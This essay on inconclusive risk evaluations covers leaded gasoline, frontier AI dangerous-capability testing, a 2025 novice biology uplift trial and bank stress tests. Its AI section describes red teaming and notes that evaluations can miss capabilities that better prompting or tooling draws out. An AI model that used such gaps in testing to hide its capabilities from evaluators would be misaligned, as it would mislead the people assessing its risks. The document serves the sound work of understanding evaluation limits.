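# Inconclusive evaluation results and regulatory inaction in risk regulation

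## Risk assessment, regulation and the charge of unjustified delay

Risk regulation is the branch of government that handles products and activities that may cause harm, such as medicines, chemicals, fuels, banks and, since 2023, the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Authorities in all these fields depend on evaluations, or assessments, which are organised attempts to find out how dangerous something is, from laboratory tests to bank inspections. Often the results are unclear or mildly reassuring, and the authority puts off further action. Critics argue that authorities do this too readily and that people are harmed in the meantime.

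Leaded gasoline in the United States is an early example. Tetraethyl lead, an additive that stops engines from knocking, went on sale in gasoline in 1923. In October 1924, five workers died and 35 others fell severely ill at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey that processed the concentrated compound (Rosner and Markowitz, *A 'Gift of God'?*, 1985). The manufacturer suspended sales the following May, and the Surgeon General appointed a committee to find out whether the finished fuel endangered the public.

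The committee had about seven months to investigate. Its report to the U.S. Public Health Service (1926) describes examinations of 252 men. They were drivers and garage workers in Ohio, some of whom used leaded fuel, and a comparison group from two factories with a known lead-dust problem. Apart from the doctor who took each man's work history, no examiner knew who belonged to which group. The doctors found no clear case of lead poisoning among the men who used leaded fuel. Drivers excreted about the same amount of lead whichever fuel they used. Among garage workers, 15 per cent of those who handled leaded gasoline exceeded 0.3 milligrams of lead per gram of ash in their stools, compared with 6 per cent of those who handled ordinary gasoline. Over 80 per cent of the factory workers exceeded that level. The committee concluded that there were "no good grounds for prohibiting" the fuel if proper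 regulations controlled its sale and use. It also warned that longer exposure might bring on chronic disease, and that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse".

When a second committee met 33 years later, it reported that nobody had carried out the studies the first committee had asked for (U.S. Public Health Service, *Report, Surgeon General's Ad Hoc Committee on Tetraethyl Lead*, 1959). No state had adopted the proposed regulations, apparently because the manufacturer's promise to follow them voluntarily had removed the pressure to do so. Over the same period, yearly consumption of tetraethyl lead rose from about 1 million pounds to a peak of 510 million. The industry now wanted to raise the maximum dose from three to four cubic centimetres per gallon. The committee said that a conclusive answer was impossible for lack of medical data, but that the available data did not point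 to a significantly greater hazard. It asked for the increase to be gradual and again asked for studies. By September, the Ethyl Corporation (1959) had told its customers that they could use up to four cubic centimetres per gallon.

### From suspicion to decision

Most risk regulation follows roughly the same sequence. Someone suspects a hazard because workers fall ill or a substance resembles a known poison. A company, a university or a government agency then evaluates it. An authority looks at the result and can restrict the product, permit it (with or without conditions), order more study, or do nothing.

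An adverse finding points to a danger. A reassuring result lowers a reasonable estimate of the danger, even if only slightly. An inconclusive result is compatible with both the presence and the absence of a danger large enough to call for action. A null result is a finding of no statistically significant effect, meaning none that stands out clearly from chance. Depending on the study's precision, it may rule out a large danger or may be inconclusive.

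A single study can produce null, adverse and inconclusive results on different questions. In 1926 the committee had a null result on symptoms and a slight adverse finding on lead absorption in garages. Its evidence on chronic harm to the general public was inconclusive, and could hardly have been otherwise, because all 252 subjects were adult men and those who worked with leaded fuel had done so for about two years.

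The effect of an unclear result depends heavily on the default outcome, which is what happens to a product if the authority decides nothing. By default, leaded gasoline could be sold, and the Public Health Service had no legal power over the lead content of fuel in any case. For a new medicine, the default is that the company may not sell it. The default usually reflects a burden of proof, a rule about which side must produce the evidence and loses if the evidence is unclear.

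### Two ways of being wrong

An authority that has to decide on uncertain evidence can restrict something harmless or permit something harmful. The usual labels for these errors are confusing because they are used in opposite ways. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), a collection of case histories, calls a needless restriction a "false positive" and an ignored hazard a "false negative". Carpenter and Ting, who study drug approvals in *Regulatory Error with Endogenous Agendas*, call the approval of a bad product a "Type I error", which statisticians equate with a false positive. "Wrongful restriction" and "wrongful permission" are clearer, and they leave "false negative" free to describe a test or study that misses a real danger. This distinction is useful because an authority can also wrongly permit a product after a test has detected the danger.

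Wrongly permitting a harmful product is often harder to notice at the time than wrongly restricting a safe one. A company that loses a product knows what it has lost and can hire lawyers to argue its case. Most of the people harmed by leaded gasoline did not know they had been harmed. Each absorbed a little lead, which slightly lowered their cognitive ability, and no family doctor could have traced that effect to car exhaust. *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures*, a review of the research, reports that until 1979 there was no convincing evidence that relatively low exposure reduced children's IQ. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimate that more than 170 million living Americans had high lead levels as small children.

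Critics of the US Food and Drug Administration make the opposite complaint. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* points out that the victims of a bad drug are identifiable and may appear on television, while patients who die for want of a drug still under review are anonymous. On this view, a drug regulator is too alert to wrongful permissions and overlooks wrongful restrictions. Both sides can be right about their own field. A quick, distinctive harm, such as liver failure a few weeks after a patient starts a new pill, is traceable to its cause, but a loss of a few IQ points is not, and neither is a death from a disease that an unapproved drug might have cured.

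Researchers disagree about how common each error is. For its first volume of case histories (2001), the European Environment Agency invited industry representatives to submit examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, and received none that it considered suitable. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, reviewed 88 alleged cases and accepted only four as genuine. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that they had counted many highly uncertain risks as real. The objection has some force, because a ban ends the exposure and so removes much of the chance to learn whether it was harmful, which makes needless bans hard to identify afterwards. Four is probably too low a count, though nobody can say by how much. Case histories of known hazards also cannot show how many early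 warnings proved unfounded.

### Deferral, refusal and neglect

Regulatory inaction is the continued absence of a binding measure. McConnell and 't Hart (2019), in *Inaction and public policy*, add the condition that the authority must have had a plausible alternative that it did not take. Without this condition, anything a government did not do would count as inaction.

Regulatory inaction can take three forms. In deferral, the authority postpones its decision until more evidence arrives. In a reasoned refusal, it considers the case and decides on the merits not to act. In neglect, it makes no decision at all. Deferral is an ordinary part of government. Sunstein and Vermeule (2014) observe in *The Law of "Not Now"* that American agencies frequently put decisions off, and that limited resources oblige them to set priorities. Agencies still have a general duty to act within a reasonable time,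 which the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* cites while acknowledging that reasoned decisions take time.

A refusal on the merits and a deferral call for different criticisms. An authority that refuses on the merits has given reasons, which critics can attack. One that defers implicitly promises that the missing evidence will be gathered and reviewed. In 1926 the committee refused a ban on the merits and, in the same letter, deferred the question of long-term harm, but nobody kept the promise that this deferral implied.

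It is less clear whether that failure was neglect. Robert Kehoe, the scientist who ran the later studies for the Ethyl Corporation, wrote that it had seemed better to continue the research at the industry's expense than at the public's. Rosner and Markowitz treat this as directly contradicting the committee's recommendation. Officials in Washington may have seen the outcome as an oversight, while the company saw a sensible arrangement. McConnell and 't Hart sort inaction by what drives it: calculation, ideology, obstruction by powerful actors, lack of means, or blind spots. They warn that how to classify a given case is often open to dispute, as it is with lead.

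### Frontier AI and dangerous-capability evaluations

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. The same abilities might help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company's network. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause serious harm of this kind.

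In the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, staff of this British government body describe the main methods:

- Automated tests put large sets of questions to the model, and a second model marks the answers against a key that experts wrote.
- Agent tests give the model software tools and a task to complete by itself, such as finding a piece of text that the testers have hidden in a computer system.
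- In red teaming, specialists spend time with the model and try to get dangerous help out of it.
- Human uplift studies compare people who have the model with people who have only existing tools such as internet search, to see how much difference it makes.

Automated tests take days, while more laborious methods can take several weeks. The Institute therefore runs the automated tests first and moves to the laborious methods when the results are worrying or surprising. This is a sensible way to save effort, but a false negative in the first round can end the inquiry. The Institute lists as an open question how far automated tests can replace the laborious methods.

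Developers and governments use capability thresholds to connect test results with decisions. A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. An example would be the ability to remove a barrier that now stops malicious actors from causing large-scale harm.

Developers run many of these evaluations on their own models. Government institutes in Britain and the United States and independent evaluators such as the nonprofit METR also test these models. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported for the American broadcaster NPR that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators, amid questions about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. The Institute's staff had earlier judged the science too young for an outside evaluator to certify a model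 as safe.

Evaluation results can be inconclusive partly because of the method itself. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) note in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that completing a task shows that a model can do it, but failing may only mean that the model lacked the right instructions or tools. In one set of security tests, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5 per cent of the software flaws of a common type. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and all of them with repeated tries. Barnett and Thiergart allow an exception in principle. If evaluators are reliably better than any likely attacker at drawing out a model's abilities, their failure to get dangerous help from it is real evidence about misuse. They do not think current evaluations meet that standard.

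### The charge in four premises

The complaint about delay is usually made all at once, with a history such as that of leaded gasoline as the proof. It consists of four separate claims:

1. Many evaluations do not settle whether a danger exists.
2. Authorities and the public treat such results as grounds for leaving things as they are.
3. Repetition strengthens this effect, so that a string of unclear or mildly reassuring results produces more confidence than it should.
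4. The resulting delay does more harm than acting earlier would have done.

Any of these can be false while the others are true, and the lead case supports them unequally.

It supports the claim about inconclusive evaluations well, but some evaluations are conclusive. In 1926, for example, people already knew without another study that concentrated tetraethyl lead could kill the workers who made it.

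The effect of unclear results on decisions is harder to establish. The committee's findings plainly had some influence, since the restriction on sales ended shortly after its work, but other factors mattered too. According to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*, a retrospective on the first federal health rule for lead in gasoline, the oil and lead industries held off government limits for 50 years, partly by funding most of the research and relying on the scientists they paid to interpret it. In the preface to its 2001 volume, the European Environment Agency suggested that a lack of political will had mattered even more in such cases, in which case a clearer result might have changed little.

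The case of lead provides little evidence about repeated testing, because there were only two government committees in 33 years and the problem was too little testing. Repetition can also be a good reason for confidence if the tests are independent of one another. It is misleading when the tests suffer from a common-mode failure, a shared weakness that makes all of them miss the same danger.

McFarland and colleagues put the total loss from lead at about 824 million IQ points as of 2015, which makes it difficult to believe that the benefits of delay justified the harm. However, their figure does not separate out the loss that an earlier limit on leaded gasoline would have prevented. A delay can also prove harmful without having been unreasonable at the time. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, predicted in 1925 that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded fuel would be in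 nearly universal use before the public noticed. Most of the public health experts at the same conference wanted firmer proof before a ban. They were wrong about the outcome, but whether they were wrong to wait depends on what they could have learned in the meantime and whether anyone was going to do the research.

Other regimes depart from this pattern in different ways. An unclear result for a new medicine also leaves things as they are, but this keeps the drug off the market, so the delay harms patients who might have benefited. Bank supervisors repeat their tests regularly, so repetition matters far more there than it did with lead. Evaluators of frontier AI often start again with each new model, and the possible harm from waiting is still largely a forecast.

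## What an inconclusive result does and does not show

In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks attempting a set of biological tasks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Active Site, the research nonprofit that ran the trial, wanted to know whether AI would help beginners to acquire skills that someone could misuse to build a virus. A random draw gave 77 participants access to the leading AI models of the time as well as the internet, and left the other 76 with the internet alone. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, reported that four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed the core sequence of three tasks. (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.)

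The trial's null result is inconclusive on some questions and reassuring on others, so two people can describe the trial very differently while both reporting its numbers correctly.

### One study, three labels

The completion rate was 5.2 per cent with AI and 6.6 per cent without it. Dividing the first by the second gives a risk ratio of 0.79, where 1 means no difference and 2 means that AI doubled the rate. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is roughly the range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well. If researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true ratio.

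The result is null because the interval includes 1. The P value leads to the same conclusion. It is the probability of a result at least this favourable to AI if AI made no difference. Here it was 0.759, and researchers conventionally call a result significant only when P is below 0.05.

Whether the result is inconclusive also depends on how large an effect would call for action. If an authority would demand stronger safeguards if AI doubled the completion rate, the trial is inconclusive, because the interval includes both 1 and 2. If the authority would act only on a tripling, the same trial is fairly conclusive, because the interval lies entirely below 3.

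A result is reassuring if it is more likely when the danger is absent than when it is present. Active Site's counts are about two and a half times as probable if AI made no difference to the completion rate as if it doubled the rate. This comparison uses the best-fitting underlying rate in each case. Someone who had thought these two possibilities equally likely should now put the probability of no difference at about 72 per cent and that of a doubling at about 28 per cent. The counts are about seven times as probable if AI made no difference as if it tripled the rate. The trial is therefore mildly reassuring about a doubling, though it cannot exclude one.

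### Absence of evidence

People often read "no significant difference" as "no difference". In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) objected to calling clinical trials that find no significant difference "negative", because such trials usually show only an absence of evidence of a difference. They cited a review of 71 trials with null results from a leading medical journal. Only 30 per cent of the trials were large enough to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting even a 50 per cent difference between the treatments.

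One of their examples is a comparison of two treatments for bleeding veins. The researchers calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100. This gave them a 5 per cent chance of a significant result if the difference they were looking for was real. They found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their confidence interval included a gap of up to 20 percentage points in cure rates.

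Only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack had found a significant benefit. When researchers combined the trials, they found that the drugs cut deaths by 22 per cent. According to Altman and Bland, the run of non-significant results had long delayed recognition of the main drug's value.

On public health, they wrote that it is usually reasonable to reject a new treatment until there is positive evidence for it, but they questioned whether absence of evidence justifies inaction on a possible hazard. The suspected hazards they listed included antimony in cot mattresses as a cause of sudden infant death, and the spread of "mad cow disease" to people. In 1996, the British government announced that the cattle disease had probably infected humans. A later British inquiry found no support for the mattress theory. Both suspicions lacked clear evidence in 1995, and no one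 could have determined from that alone which was correct.

Researchers still make this mistake in policy disputes. *Next steps after airing disagreement on a scientific issue with policy implications* criticises a laboratory experiment on a virus that may threaten wild Pacific salmon. The experimenters had rejected three hypotheses about the virus's harm to the fish because their results were not significant.

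Null results can also be informative. *Bayesian reanalysis of null results reported in medicine* examined 43 null results that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published in 2015. On average, they were strong evidence that the treatment had no effect, although the strength varied greatly and was generally higher in larger studies. *Interpreting Null Findings from Trials of Alcohol Brief Interventions*, which concerns short counselling sessions for drinkers, points out that researchers who reject such evidence may waste time and money by continuing to search for an effect that does not exist.

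### What the trial was able to detect

Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Before the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group would complete the core sequence. They calculated that about 75 people in each group would give them a 90 per cent chance of detecting a difference that large. Far fewer people in both groups completed the sequence than they had assumed, which reduced the trial's power.

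Suppose that AI had really doubled the completion rate, from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent. The calculation of power then goes as follows:

1. The true difference is 6.6 percentage points.
2. With groups of this size, the observed difference varies by chance around the true one, with a standard error of about 4.8 points.
3. The test looked only for an advantage to AI and accepted a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. The observed difference therefore had to reach about 1.645 standard errors, or 7.9 points, to count as significant.
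4. Since 6.6 is less than 7.9, a real doubling would produce a significant result less than half the time. The normal curve puts the probability at about 39 per cent.

The researchers used Fisher's exact test, which is more cautious when counts are low and reduces the power to about 29 per cent. They report a similar figure, 36 per cent, for the power to detect a doubling of the odds (successes divided by failures), and 73 per cent for a tripling. If AI had doubled the completion rate, the trial would probably have missed it. A trial would need roughly 350 people in each group to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a doubling from this low starting rate.

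Statistical power is mainly useful for planning a study. Once researchers have the data, the confidence interval is a better guide because it uses their actual results.

### How to show that an effect is small

An ordinary significance test checks whether the data contradict the assumption of no effect. Data from a small or careless study often will not contradict it even when there is an effect, so the test is a poor way to demonstrate safety. Researchers who want to show that an effect is absent or small can instead assume an effect large enough to matter and check whether the data contradict that assumption.

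In an equivalence test, researchers choose a margin in advance, meaning the largest effect they would consider unimportant. They claim equivalence only if the whole confidence interval lies inside the margin in both directions. A non-inferiority test checks only one direction. Drug researchers use it to show that a new medicine is not worse than an old one by more than the margin, and an AI evaluator could use it to show that a model does not raise novices' success by more than an agreed amount. With either test, an imprecise study fails to demonstrate safety, so researchers have a reason to make their studies larger.

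Active Site did not design its trial this way. If it had, the trial would have failed with a margin of 2, because the interval extends to 2.62, but passed with a margin of 3. Researchers have to fix the margin beforehand because anyone who chose it after seeing the interval could obtain either answer.

When a study finds no cases, a simple calculation shows how large the risk could still be. If an event has probability *p* in each trial, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*. After zero events in *n* observations, the 95 per cent interval for the true rate runs from 0 to 3/*n*. *Missing data as data* calls this the rule of three and credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

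The 1926 study of leaded gasoline found no clear case of lead poisoning among 252 men, not all of whom had used the fuel. Even if all of them had, the rule would put the upper limit on the poisoning rate at 3/252, or about 1.2 per cent. Among a million similar people, that would allow up to 12,000 cases. To lower the limit to one in 10,000, the doctors would have had to examine 30,000 men without finding a case.

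The rule also assumes that the people in the sample resemble the people at risk, and that the examination would have caught the harm. Neither assumption held for chronic disease in 1926. Likewise, if 100 attempts to get dangerous help from an AI model all fail, the upper limit of 3 per cent applies only to attempts of that kind, not to those by a more skilled attacker.

### What the Active Site trial excludes

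The result looks much more decisive in percentage points than as a risk ratio. The interval runs from a loss of 9.9 points to a gain of 6.9. It excludes both the gain of 21.6 points that the researchers had planned for and the gain of 15 points that a panel of forecasters had predicted, from 12 per cent without AI to 27 per cent with it.

As ratios, however, the two predictions are about 2.1 and 2.3, which the trial does not rule out. The two measures give different results because both predictions were based on many more novices succeeding without AI than did in the trial. The difference in percentage points is more useful for estimating how many novices could do this work with AI's help. Someone who already has an estimate of a small risk, and wants to know how much AI might multiply it, needs the ratio more.

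| Effect of AI on completing the core sequence | Does the trial exclude it? |
|---|---|
| Completion rate falls by half | No |
| No effect | No |
| Gain of 5 percentage points | No |
| Completion rate doubles | No |
| Completion rate triples | Yes |
| Gain of 15 percentage points (forecasters' median) | Yes |
| Gain of 21.6 percentage points (planning assumption) | Yes |

Because so few people finished the core sequence, Hong and colleagues also combined the data from all five tasks in the trial. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the statistical model is right, there is a 95 per cent probability that the true value lies in that range. They also estimated an 85.5 per cent probability that AI provides some benefit. This analysis is more sensitive than the main one, but the researchers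 devised it after the trial, and it assumes that the effects on different tasks are related.

Other results also favoured the AI group, which did better at four of the five tasks and at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. The second figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone who gets far in a task has passed all its earlier steps. Among participants who attended nearly every session, 80 per cent of the AI group succeeded at cell culture, one of the core tasks, compared with 62.5 per cent of the internet group. That difference was statistically significant, but the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. A reader who cares about partial progress could therefore treat the trial as a weak adverse finding, although most people know it for its null result.

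None of these figures covers experts, better-trained users or later models. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of worst-case risk.

### Large gains on a computer

In the same month, February 2026, Zhang, Knight and colleagues published what looks like the opposite result. Their study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices who had access to AI with novices who had only the internet. Both groups worked on biological problems that could be solved entirely on a computer. The problems were divided into eight sets, and participants had up to 13 hours for the hardest. AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. The researchers had results from experts working without AI for four of the sets, and novices with AI did better than those experts on three of them.

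The summary of the study describes this as "4.16 times more accurate", and later accounts repeat the phrase. The figure is an odds ratio, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Accuracy rose by a factor of about three and a half, which is still a large gain.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the studies. An odds ratio of 4.16 for completing the core sequence would be above the range that fits Active Site's data, which ends at about 3. But the two studies measured different things, which could explain the gap. Participants in the computer study succeeded by correctly answering a defined question. Those in the laboratory had to work out what to do, carry it out by hand and succeed at all three core tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests from the two studies that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory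 work.

The participants also differed. Some people in the computer study had experience evaluating AI models and writing instructions for them. Active Site gave its participants four hours of training, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Even in the computer study, the models often scored higher alone than the novices using them did.

The computer study also has weaknesses. Ten people did all the short-answer tasks, switching between working with and without AI, and another 47 did the longer programming tasks. Everyone knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried. On one long virology task, the AI group did no better than the group without AI, possibly because everyone had received the key scientific paper. Zhang and colleagues leave open how far their results would apply in a physical laboratory.

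### How people read the trial

One reason to treat the trial as real evidence against a large effect is that its results fell below what most forecasters expected. While it was under way, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that most of them overestimated both how many novices would succeed and how much AI would help. The median virologist expected 30 per cent of novices to complete the core sequence without AI and 40 per cent with it. Superforecasters came closest, at 8 and 16 per cent, but even their forecast for the AI group was above the plausible range for that group's true rate, 2 to 13 per cent.

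On these numbers, people who had expected AI to turn a quarter or more of novices into competent virus builders were wrong about the models of mid-2025. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, claims "some confidence there was not a large effect", but notes that the intervals are wide. This seems fair if "large" means large by the standard of the forecasts. Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, adds in an essay for METR that experts had disagreed about how well novices would do without AI, and that the trial gave them a baseline for judging later results.

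The forecasters changed their minds only a little. The institute had asked them for the probability that a disease outbreak of human origin would kill at least 100,000 people or cause a trillion dollars of damage in 2028. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. The trial may not explain the whole change, because the respondents had also seen one another's forecasts.

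A small revision is consistent with how they saw the link between laboratory skill and outbreaks. When asked to imagine a later trial in which AI raised novices' success fivefold, from 5 to 25 per cent, they put the risk of an outbreak at 0.7 per cent, a little more than double their original estimate. If a fivefold gain would only about double the estimated risk, failing to find a gain should not reduce it by much.

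Righetti, too, thought the trial had shown that the risk from current AI was lower than most experts had supposed, but argued that it should not be the only basis for assessing risk. Such a trial measures the combined effect of the model's ability and the participants' skill in using it. If people become better at using AI, or others build tools that make it easier to use, the same model could help more than it did in the trial. Other commentators questioned the choice of novices. Someone with partial training may need help with only one or two difficult steps, and could benefit from AI long before a complete beginner does.

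The most detailed challenge concerns the reason for the null result. A popular explanation was that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire only through practice and a chatbot cannot supply. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) warned in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that biosecurity professionals risked relying too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. The following month, researchers at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND published an analysis of the participants' notebooks and conversations with AI.

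Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined a planning step that people could complete entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having passed this step. Only 12 of them succeeded at the task, which suggested that a lack of practical skill had stopped the rest. The notebooks showed that only 29 people had worked from a plan that could succeed, and that many of the others had received wrong advice from the models. If 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate for the practical part was as high as 41 per cent, about twice what it had seemed.

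This finding complicates the division between digital and physical work, because the models failed at a digital step. It does not change the trial's estimate of how much AI helped in mid-2025, since bad advice was part of what users of those models received. No one can know how many people with a faulty plan would have failed anyway. The finding matters mainly for predictions about later models. A lack of practical skill may persist across model generations, but developers can correct wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the important mistakes.

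The forecasters expected slower progress. After seeing the result, they predicted that 7 per cent of novices with AI would complete the core sequence if Active Site repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11 per cent in 2030. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with more advanced models as future work. A repeat of the same size would be unlikely to detect the difference between 5 and 7 per cent, so it could easily produce another null result even if the forecasters were right that AI had become more helpful.

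## Repeated reassuring results: bank stress tests and financial inspections

If Active Site repeated its trial and again found no clear effect, the second result would add reassurance only to the extent that the second trial could catch something the first had missed. The same applies to any series of tests. Financial supervisors have long examined the same firms repeatedly, and in several well-known cases a firm collapsed or turned out to be a fraud after repeated examinations had found no problems.

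### How much a run of clear results should reassure

If 200 of 1,000 products are dangerous, the prior probability of danger, meaning the probability before any test, is 20 per cent. A test that detects 60 per cent of dangerous products and never raises a false alarm will find 120 of the 200 and miss 80. Those 80 and the 800 safe products all get a clear result, so the probability that one of them is dangerous is 80 out of 880, or 9.1 per cent.

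Suppose a second test is independent of the first, so it has the same 60 per cent chance of catching each dangerous product the first one missed. It catches 48 of the 80, which leaves 32 dangerous products among 832, or 3.8 per cent. After five independent tests, about two dangerous products remain among 802, or about 0.26 per cent. After *n* clear results, the probability that a product is dangerous is 0.2 × 0.4^*n* / (0.2 × 0.4^*n* + 0.8).

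In the extreme case of common-mode failure, however, every test misses the same 80 products, perhaps because all the tests check for the wrong kind of harm. Later tests then catch nothing new, and the probability stays at 9.1 per cent after five tests or 50.

Most real series probably lie between these extremes. Suppose that no test can detect 20 of the 200 dangerous products, and that each test has a two-thirds chance of catching any of the other 180. The first test again catches 120, but the probability that a product is dangerous stays above 2.4 per cent however many tests it passes.

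| Clear results in a row | Tests are independent | One dangerous product in ten is invisible to all tests | All tests miss the same products |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 4.8% | 9.1% |
| 5 | 0.26% | 2.5% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 0.003% | 2.4% | 9.1% |

The first row is the same in all three columns, so knowing how many dangers a single test catches is not enough to judge how much to trust a series of tests. It is also necessary to know why the test misses the others.

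The calculation also assumes that each test has some chance of finding the danger and that the product stays the same. A test that does not cover the danger leaves the probability at 20 per cent. A firm that was sound when supervisors tested it may take on new risks the following month.

### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

A stress test estimates how much a financial firm would lose in an imagined crisis and whether its capital would cover the loss. Capital is the shareholders' stake in the firm, which absorbs losses before lenders lose anything. Before 2008, American supervisors had tied capital requirements to a stress test only once, for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-chartered companies that buy or guarantee home loans. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, reconstructed much of that test to find out what went wrong.

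Congress created a supervisor for the two companies in 1992, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO). It took OFHEO almost ten years to develop the test, which came into force in 2002 and worked as follows:

1. A statistical model predicted how many borrowers would default or repay early. OFHEO had estimated it from loans made between 1979 and 1997.
2. OFHEO adjusted the model to reflect a severe regional slump, using losses on loans made in four southern states in 1983 and 1984.
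3. Each quarter, it applied the model to the companies' current loans over ten imagined years. House prices followed the path they had taken in the south-central states from 1984 to 1993. Interest rates rose sharply in one version and fell sharply in the other.
4. It calculated how much capital the companies would need to survive the worse version, and added 30 per cent for management and operational risk.

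Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac both reported more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters that the rule was in force. When the rule took effect, three prominent economists concluded in a paper in Fannie Mae's series that the risk of insolvency for a company meeting the standard was "effectively zero". In early 2008, with house prices already falling, the results still showed ample capital. That September, the government declared both companies insolvent and took control of them. The Treasury eventually gave them $187.5 billion.

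The 24 results were close to being a single test that OFHEO ran 24 times. If they had been independent tests of the kind in the calculation above, they would have reduced a 20 per cent probability of danger to less than one in ten billion. OFHEO never re-estimated the model, although lending practices had changed since the 1990s. At the end of 2007, the model predicted that about 0.5 per cent of the companies' standard 30-year loans would default within two years, but about 2 per cent did.

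The test's crisis scenario was also mild. House prices rose slightly for the first two and a half years, when new loans are increasingly likely to default, and then fell 11 per cent from their peak. In the real crisis they fell 18 per cent. Frame and colleagues criticise the assumption that prices would rise at first. They do not blame OFHEO for failing to foresee an 18 per cent fall, which had no precedent in the national figures and surprised most of the market.

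They also calculated that regularly updating the model and adding information such as borrowers' credit scores would have revealed a capital shortage about a year earlier than the original model. If OFHEO had also used the house price falls that later occurred, the shortage would have been apparent by the end of 2006, almost two years before the rescue. This second estimate depends on hindsight, and the whole reconstruction covers only the 30-year fixed-rate loans that made up about three-quarters of the business.

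Even the improved test covered only loans that the companies already held. More than half of the loans that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so no test in 2005 could have included them. Congress's audit office had advised OFHEO in 2002 not to make assumptions about future lending because they would be speculative. The advice was reasonable, but it meant that each reassuring result covered only the loans held that quarter and could not show whether the company would stay sound.

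It is harder to say how far the reassuring results caused the inaction, because OFHEO had little freedom to act on worse ones. By law, anyone with the relevant data had to be able to repeat the test, so OFHEO published every equation, and any change to the test would have required a cumbersome public procedure. OFHEO had no power to raise the minimum capital requirement and depended on Congress for its yearly budget. The two companies spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007. Frame and colleagues argue that OFHEO's staff would have been reluctant to make changes that hurt the companies. On this account, political weakness helps explain both the outdated test and the inaction, and the reassuring results made the inaction easier to defend.

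### The European tests of 2010 and 2011

In July 2010, the Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS) published the results of a test of whether Europe's banks could absorb large losses, including losses on government debt. Seven of 91 banks failed, according to The Global Treasurer's *EU Bank Stress Tests Receive Mixed Response from Industry* (2010). They were Germany's Hypo Real Estate, the Agricultural Bank of Greece and five Spanish savings banks, and together they had to raise €3.5 billion. Many critics thought the test was too easy.

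To pass the stress test, a bank needed Tier 1 capital, a standard category of loss-absorbing funds, worth at least 6 per cent of its risk-weighted assets. Retail Banker International's *Just 7 of 91 European banks failed* notes that this exceeded the legal minimum of 4 per cent, but that the results depended partly on continued government support for 38 institutions.

Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed the European supervisors' stress test. Four months later, the cost of rescuing its banks had overwhelmed Ireland's public finances, and the country had to agree an €85 billion rescue programme with the European Union and the International Monetary Fund. In March 2011, the Irish central bank published the results of its own, harsher test, which used outside analysts' estimates of the losses on the banks' loans. It concluded that the two banks needed more than €18 billion in capital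 between them, about five times the shortfall that the European supervisors had found across the whole continent. The economy had worsened in the meantime, but much of the difference came from different people assessing the same loans with different methods.

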